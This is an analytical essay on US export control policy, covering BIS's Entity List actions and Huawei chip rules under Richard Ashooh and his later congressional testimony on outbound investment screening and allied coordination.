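BIS listed the police bodies and companies on foreign policy grounds. It said the police bodies had taken part in human rights abuses against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, including mass detention and high-technology surveillance, and that the companies had enabled such abuses. It did not argue that the companies' AI gave China a military advantage. But when BIS listed 13 Chinese entities for developing advanced chips in October 2023, it cited the use of AI in weapons as well as surveillance.

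Before the listing, a US supplier could usually sell SenseTime an EAR99 product without a licence. After 9 October the supplier needed one, and there was a presumption of refusal for all but a few items, such as protective gear against chemical and biological agents. BIS could do this without describing any AI technology, but the listing restricted only what the companies bought. They could keep developing their own software and selling it to the police, as long as they could meet their needs with hardware they already had or hardware outside US jurisdiction.

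The End-User Review Committee made this decision too. Its chair worked in the Office of the Assistant Secretary, so Ashooh's office was closely involved, but neither the signature nor the office's role shows what Ashooh argued for.

### The May 2020 rule on Huawei's chips

Huawei could still get chips after it was put on the Entity List, because its subsidiary HiSilicon designed them and foreign foundries (chip factories) made them. The EAR already covered foreign products that contained more than a set share of controlled US parts, but a chip can depend heavily on US tools without containing any US parts. The U.S. Department of Commerce accused Huawei of undermining the listing in this way when it announced the new rule in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. Ross's phrase "our rules exploited by Huawei" suggests that Huawei had found a gap in the rules and had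 not necessarily broken them.

BIS closed part of the gap on 15 May 2020 by extending its foreign direct product rule, under which a foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR if it is made directly from certain US technology or software. The extension adds two kinds of items (Federal Register, 2020). The first is anything Huawei or a listed affiliate develops with specified US technology or software. If HiSilicon engineers in Shenzhen use US design software to lay out a chip, the design itself becomes subject to US rules.

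The second is anything a foreign plant makes from a Huawei design, if equipment essential to production is the product of specified US technology or software. A foundry in Taiwan that makes HiSilicon's chip on such a machine needs a US licence to ship it to Huawei, even if the foundry is foreign-owned, the machine is foreign-made and the chip never passes through the United States. The requirement applies only if the foundry knows the chip is going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

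The rule still let Huawei buy some foreign chips. Neither addition normally covered chips that another company had designed for general sale, because Huawei had not developed the design. BIS also let foundries ship chips without a licence until 14 September if they had started producing them before 15 May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) amended the rule again in August, after Ashooh had left, and removed the temporary general licence.

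This rule gave the United States much more influence over Huawei than the original listing had, because foreign foundries depended on US equipment. It also made foreign companies follow a US policy that their own governments had not necessarily adopted. BIS has since written similar rules for Russia, Belarus and Iran.

Ashooh's role in the chip rule is unclear. Shepardson and Freifeld (2020), in *Senior U.S. Commerce official instrumental in pushing Huawei curbs to resign*, described Earl Comstock, the Commerce Department's policy director, as a driving force behind the effort to restrict foreign shipments to Huawei. Comstock helped persuade the Defense Department to accept a draft rule it initially opposed. He resigned in March 2020, two months before BIS issued the chip rule, so other officials must have finished the work, but that doesn't show that Ashooh led it.

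### Huawei standards, aircraft engines and the resignation

In June 2020 BIS loosened one of its restrictions on Huawei, which had affected work in standards organisations. Engineers from competing companies use these bodies to agree on technical specifications, for example so that one company's phone works on another's network. Huawei had remained a member of many of these bodies after May 2019, and US companies were unsure what they could say in meetings without a licence.

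The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let companies share technology with Huawei without a licence if it was EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and if they shared it to develop or revise a standard. More sensitive technology still needed a licence. A US engineer could therefore explain an EAR99 method to a standards committee that included Huawei, but could not send Huawei the same method to help it build a product.

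BIS said the change was needed so that US companies could have their proposals considered, which made it at least as much a concession to them as to Huawei. It covered only Huawei and its affiliates, so it didn't help US engineers on standards committees that included SenseTime. According to HSToday, companies told BIS they were still uncertain about standards bodies with other listed members. BIS later issued another rule to address this.

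Freifeld (2020), in the Reuters report *U.S. Commerce official resigns, viewed as moderating voice on China export issues*, says that Ashooh signed the standards rule. Freifeld also credits him with a role in letting General Electric continue to supply engines for a new Chinese passenger airliner, but does not say what that role was. The engine decision is weak evidence that Ashooh himself was a moderate, because President Trump had already expressed alarm that new restrictions might block those sales, and even an official who favoured tough controls might well have gone along with it.

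The standards rule is somewhat better evidence, though Ashooh had also signed the Hikvision listing, which Freifeld counted among the stronger restrictions. People familiar with Ashooh told Reuters that he was neither a hardliner nor a dove. Kevin Wolf, the previous assistant secretary, called him "neither an ideologue nor a pushover". Wolf was by then advising companies on export controls at Akin Gump, so this is partly the view of the industry BIS regulated.

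Reuters reported Ashooh's resignation on 1 July 2020. Only Ross had served longer among the department's Senate-confirmed political appointees. A spokesman confirmed that the resignation would take effect on 16 July but declined to say why Ashooh was leaving. Freifeld did not report a reason either, so any connection to the disputes over Huawei would be a guess.

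## What has Ashooh argued since leaving government?

Ashooh became a vice president at Lam Research and testified to Congress three times between September 2022 and January 2024, mainly about outbound investment, which is American investment in companies abroad. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States, but in 2022 no agency reviewed most American investment abroad. Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn had proposed a bill requiring investors to notify the government of certain deals in countries such as China and allowing the President to prohibit some of them. Ashooh shared their worry about China, but argued each time that Congress should adapt the powers it already had before creating a new regime.

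### The case for adapting existing powers

In his three written statements, which share much of their text, Ashooh asks Congress to define the threat narrowly. In September 2022 he warned that many legitimate worries about China are not national security threats, and that "if everything is a threat, then nothing is". His model was the 2018 debate over joint ventures, in which Congress narrowed its concern to technology transfer and then left the matter to export controls.

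The bill's supporters had given Ashooh some reason to argue for limiting screening to national security. In the Senate Banking Committee's hearing record, *Examining Outbound Investment* (2023), Casey cites 3.7 million jobs lost to China and the shortage of protective equipment in the pandemic, as well as the Chinese military. Screening meant to address all of these concerns could cover almost any factory an American company builds in China. Senator Pat Toomey feared it would become a back door for protectionism. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an Indiana University professor who supported screening, also wanted to limit it to national security.

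Ashooh was a little less strict when Senator Jon Tester asked about foreigners buying farmland. He agreed that food security had become a national security issue, and thought CFIUS already had the authority to deal with it if Congress helped get the definitions right.

Ashooh also wanted every agency to use one definition of critical technology. Since 2018, CFIUS has taken its definition largely from the CCL and the State Department's munitions list. Ashooh said in 2024 that agencies had previously wasted time debating which technologies matter. The Treasury also used the country groups in the EAR instead of drawing up its own. If outbound screening used the same lists, then once BIS added a chip-making tool to the CCL, the government could review both foreign investment in the tool's American maker and American investment in a Chinese competitor without defining the tool again.

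This would save work, but outbound screening would miss any technology the CCL omits. BIS added only one kind of AI software to the list during Ashooh's tenure. A rule tied to that entry would have left American funds free to back nearly any Chinese AI company. Robert Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, worried instead that officials would use a narrow AI entry to justify restricting AI investment generally. Bauerle Danzman suggested starting from the export control lists and then adding a few uncontrolled technologies after public comment. That is probably the better design for AI, because investors often back a company well before anyone can describe its technology precisely enough for the CCL.

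### The "support" hook

Ashooh's most specific proposal was that the government could use the EAR's definition of "support" as a regulatory "hook" for limits on investment. Under these rules, US persons (citizens, permanent residents and companies) need a licence to support certain activities abroad, such as weapons of mass destruction programmes and the work of some foreign military-intelligence bodies, even if they export nothing. In January 2021, six months after Ashooh left government, BIS spelled out what "support" means and included financing.

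If a Chinese chipmaker is on the Entity List, an American toolmaker needs a licence to sell it an etching machine, but a California fund can invest $50 million in it without asking BIS. The 2021 definition doesn't change that, because being on the Entity List is not one of the activities it covers. If the government extended the definition to companies under export restrictions, the fund would need a licence too. BIS already has the list of companies, a licensing procedure and enforcement agents. But it might not have enough staff, since it was short of engineers in 2019 and would now need people who understand venture capital. Ashooh acknowledged that the idea needed further study.

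Toomey was not sure that money was the problem. He said China has plenty of its own, so critics of outbound investment must be worried about expertise and ways of doing business. Ashooh disagreed and said "cash money" was the only specific gap. The EAR already cover know-how because they define technology mainly as information, so the manual for a controlled product is also controlled. But Ashooh could give no example of a restricted company receiving American money, because he had never come across one at BIS.

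Bauerle Danzman described benefits other than cash and controlled information. A venture capitalist may sit on a company's board, introduce it to customers and lend it credibility with other investors. A multinational that buys from local suppliers teaches them quality control and management. She knew of worrying transactions but didn't want to name the companies, so she gave the senators a hypothetical one in which an American firm invests in a Chinese company that is developing its own version of controlled chip-design software, without using any controlled US technology. BIS would have no export to license. Peter Harrell, who had recently left the Biden White House, made the same point about Chinese chipmakers in the House Financial Services Committee's *Combatting the Economic Threat from China* (2023).

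Ashooh was right that the EAR cover much of what people call know-how. But they don't cover an introduction to a customer, and I wouldn't expect a control written for technical data to. The lack of examples at BIS is also weak evidence, because BIS saw export applications and inbound deals. Bauerle Danzman told the senators that existing data on American investment in China were too coarse to assess individual transactions.

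The hook could still cover her example if Congress tied it to the technology a Chinese company is developing. Toomey proposed roughly this limit. Investors would notify the government only of direct investments in Chinese entities working on technology that Americans would need a licence to export. Bauerle Danzman said her starting point was similar. The witnesses therefore agreed more about which deals mattered than about whether the government needed a new regime to review them.

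### The outbound investment law

President Biden created a new regime by executive order in August 2023. Toomey had objected to using an executive order, and Thomas Feddo, who had overseen CFIUS at the Treasury, had told the senators it would be a significant mistake. Bauerle Danzman had thought an order might be a good first step because it allowed experimentation, and had noted that CFIUS began with one in 1975.

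Biden's order covers Chinese companies in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's rules under it took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit some investments and require investors to report others. For AI, the prohibition depends partly on the system's purpose and how much computing power the company used to train it. The order also cites the managerial help and contacts that come with American investment, which was Bauerle Danzman's argument.

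In January 2024, after the order but before the final rules, Ashooh was still asking Congress to consider improving current powers before "implementing a complex new regime". Congress instead put the outbound programme into law through the annual defence bill in December 2025, adding technologies such as hypersonics. Ashooh lost the main argument, but the Treasury did part of what the testimony asked for by limiting its rules to a few technologies and using a performance threshold from the Commerce Control List for advanced chips.

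### From Wassenaar to a smaller group

Ashooh's view of allied controls changed more than his view of outbound investment. In January 2018 he told the Senate that export controls are "significantly more effective" when countries adopt them together. The aim was for every country that could produce a sensitive technology to control it, so that buyers of concern could not go to another supplier. He presented Wassenaar and the three other regimes as the way to do this, and did not suggest replacing or adding to them.

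By February 2023 Ashooh thought the export control regimes had worked well in the past but were "ill-suited for complex technology supply chains". The United States had been dealing with semiconductors ad hoc, and Ashooh wanted a smaller group of countries to agree on a system for acting together when needed. The 2024 statement named quantum computing, AI and semiconductor development as fields in which a handful of countries have the most advanced capabilities. It also proposed that the agreement cover the financing of these technologies. The group would work alongside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

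The reasoning is much the same as in 2018, since a control has to cover the countries that can make the product. Wassenaar is poorly suited to doing that for advanced chips. Most of its 42 members make no leading-edge chip equipment, and it decides by consensus, so Russia can block a proposal. The US proposal on geospatial AI software made no progress there before the US control expired.

Others at the 2023 hearing also liked smaller groups. Harrell recommended them for specific risks such as those involving semiconductors. Representative Bill Foster favoured working through the G7 but wanted to add South Korea, because Samsung was already producing some of the world's most advanced chips.

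The proposal is much less developed for AI. Ashooh mentioned AI in one sentence of the 2024 statement and not at all in the other two, and he didn't discuss AI chips in any of them. A group of producers could agree on which etching machines to control, but it is harder to see what they would agree on for AI software, because it is easy to copy and China is one of the leading producers.

### Lam's stake in the argument

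Ashooh put more weight on allies with each appearance. Near the end of his September 2022 written statement, he asked for "some consideration" of alignment with partner nations. In February 2023 he called alignment a "high priority", and in 2024 he made it one of his three main recommendations. He warned in the second and third statements, but not the first, that unilateral policy "will ultimately fail".

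The United States imposed its October 2022 controls on chips and chip-making equipment eight days after the first hearing, before Japan and the Netherlands had adopted similar controls. Lam makes machines that deposit thin layers of material on silicon wafers and etch patterns into them. China accounted for 31 percent of its revenue in the year to June 2022. Later that month, Lam told investors that the controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023. One of its main competitors is Tokyo Electron of Japan, so Lam had a great deal to gain if Japan restricted the same sales.

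Ashooh testified as a former official each time, and told the House in 2024 that the comments were Ashooh's own. None of the written statements mentions Lam, but Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, introduced Ashooh in 2022 as Lam's vice president of global government affairs. The House witness list in 2023 also included the Lam job, though the chairman mentioned only the Commerce post when introducing Ashooh.

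Ashooh's 2018 testimony shows that he favored export controls coordinated with allies well before he joined Lam. His stronger language after October 2022 suited the company, but a former regulator with no job in the industry might also have reacted strongly to such a large unilateral control. I don't think we can tell from the testimony how much Lam's interests and his own views each mattered. His claims about lost sales and weaker American research therefore need outside evidence.

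### Does acting alone fail?

Ashooh's argument resembles the one Pelter made for BIS in 2021, that a unilateral control helps foreign suppliers and leaves American companies with less money for research. Over time the foreign supplier may take the lead, and the United States would then have less to control. Strayer added in 2022 that the United States accounts for only 24 percent of the world economy, so its technology companies depend on foreign sales.

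When Representative Ann Wagner asked about gaps in export controls in 2023, Ashooh said that a control that begins unilaterally will probably be "limited in its effectiveness", according to the House Financial Services Committee transcript. This claim is milder than the written warning that such policy will ultimately fail, and easier to defend, because other countries can adopt a control after one country introduces it.

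That is roughly what happened with chip equipment. Japan put 23 types of equipment under control in July 2023, and the Netherlands extended its licensing of lithography machines that September. The American controls had been in force for most of a year by then. If the United States had waited for its allies, China could have kept buying American machines, and the allies would have had less reason to hurry. Bauerle Danzman expected the European Union to take a long time just to reach a shared understanding of outbound investment. Wagner similarly complained that BIS held back its strict controls on Russia until after the invasion of Ukraine, when they could no longer deter it.

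Ashooh's account of investment screening also supports the United States acting before its allies. In all three statements, he credits American leadership for the fact that many allies now screen foreign investment and control exports in similar ways. Congress passed FIRRMA without waiting for allies, and Senator Chris Van Hollen recalled that the law had given them an incentive to copy CFIUS.

There is good evidence for Ashooh's side too. The American, Japanese and Dutch governments agreed on the general aim of their controls, but in October 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that differences between their rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. Clete Willems, a former Trump White House official, told the House in 2023 that the Biden administration's record on coordinating the chip controls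 was "mixed".

The same investigation makes the commercial warnings look overstated, at least for the first few years. Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five largest toolmakers, including Lam. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of the five companies' combined sales. China's share of Lam's revenue rose to 42 percent in the year to June 2024, then fell to 34 percent the following year. Most of the trade was legal because the controls covered only some tools and customers. Chinese chipmakers were probably also buying early in case of further restrictions. Lam kept a very large Chinese business after the United States acted, though we can't tell from these figures whether it will lose its lead over ten years.

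The select committee wanted allies to adopt broader and more consistent controls. Ashooh also wanted consistency, but in his statements he doesn't say how strict the common rules should be. Common rules would remove Lam's disadvantage against Tokyo Electron whether they were looser or tighter than the American ones, but their strictness matters a lot for the security goal.

### The 2024 exemptions for allies

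BIS moved some way towards the smaller group in September 2024, when it controlled certain quantum computers, advanced chip-making tools and related technology but let exporters ship them without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. That December, it extended its licence requirements to some foreign-made chip tools but exempted tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries.

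Suppose a Japanese company makes a tool that falls under the December rule. Because Japan is exempt, the company applies to its own government for a licence and doesn't need an American one. A company making the same tool in a country without an exemption may have to apply to BIS. The exemptions therefore give governments a reason to adopt their own controls, and the September rule in particular rewards governments whose controls match the American ones.

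The 2024 rules resemble Ashooh's proposal in that they focus on the countries that make the technology and don't depend on consensus at Wassenaar. But the governments have no standing agreement to decide together what to control. BIS writes the American list and decides which countries qualify, while each ally writes its own list. This lets the United States act quickly, though its allies' rules may lag whenever it changes its list. Ashooh wanted the governments to settle such questions jointly, including questions about financing the technology, which the 2024 rules don't cover.
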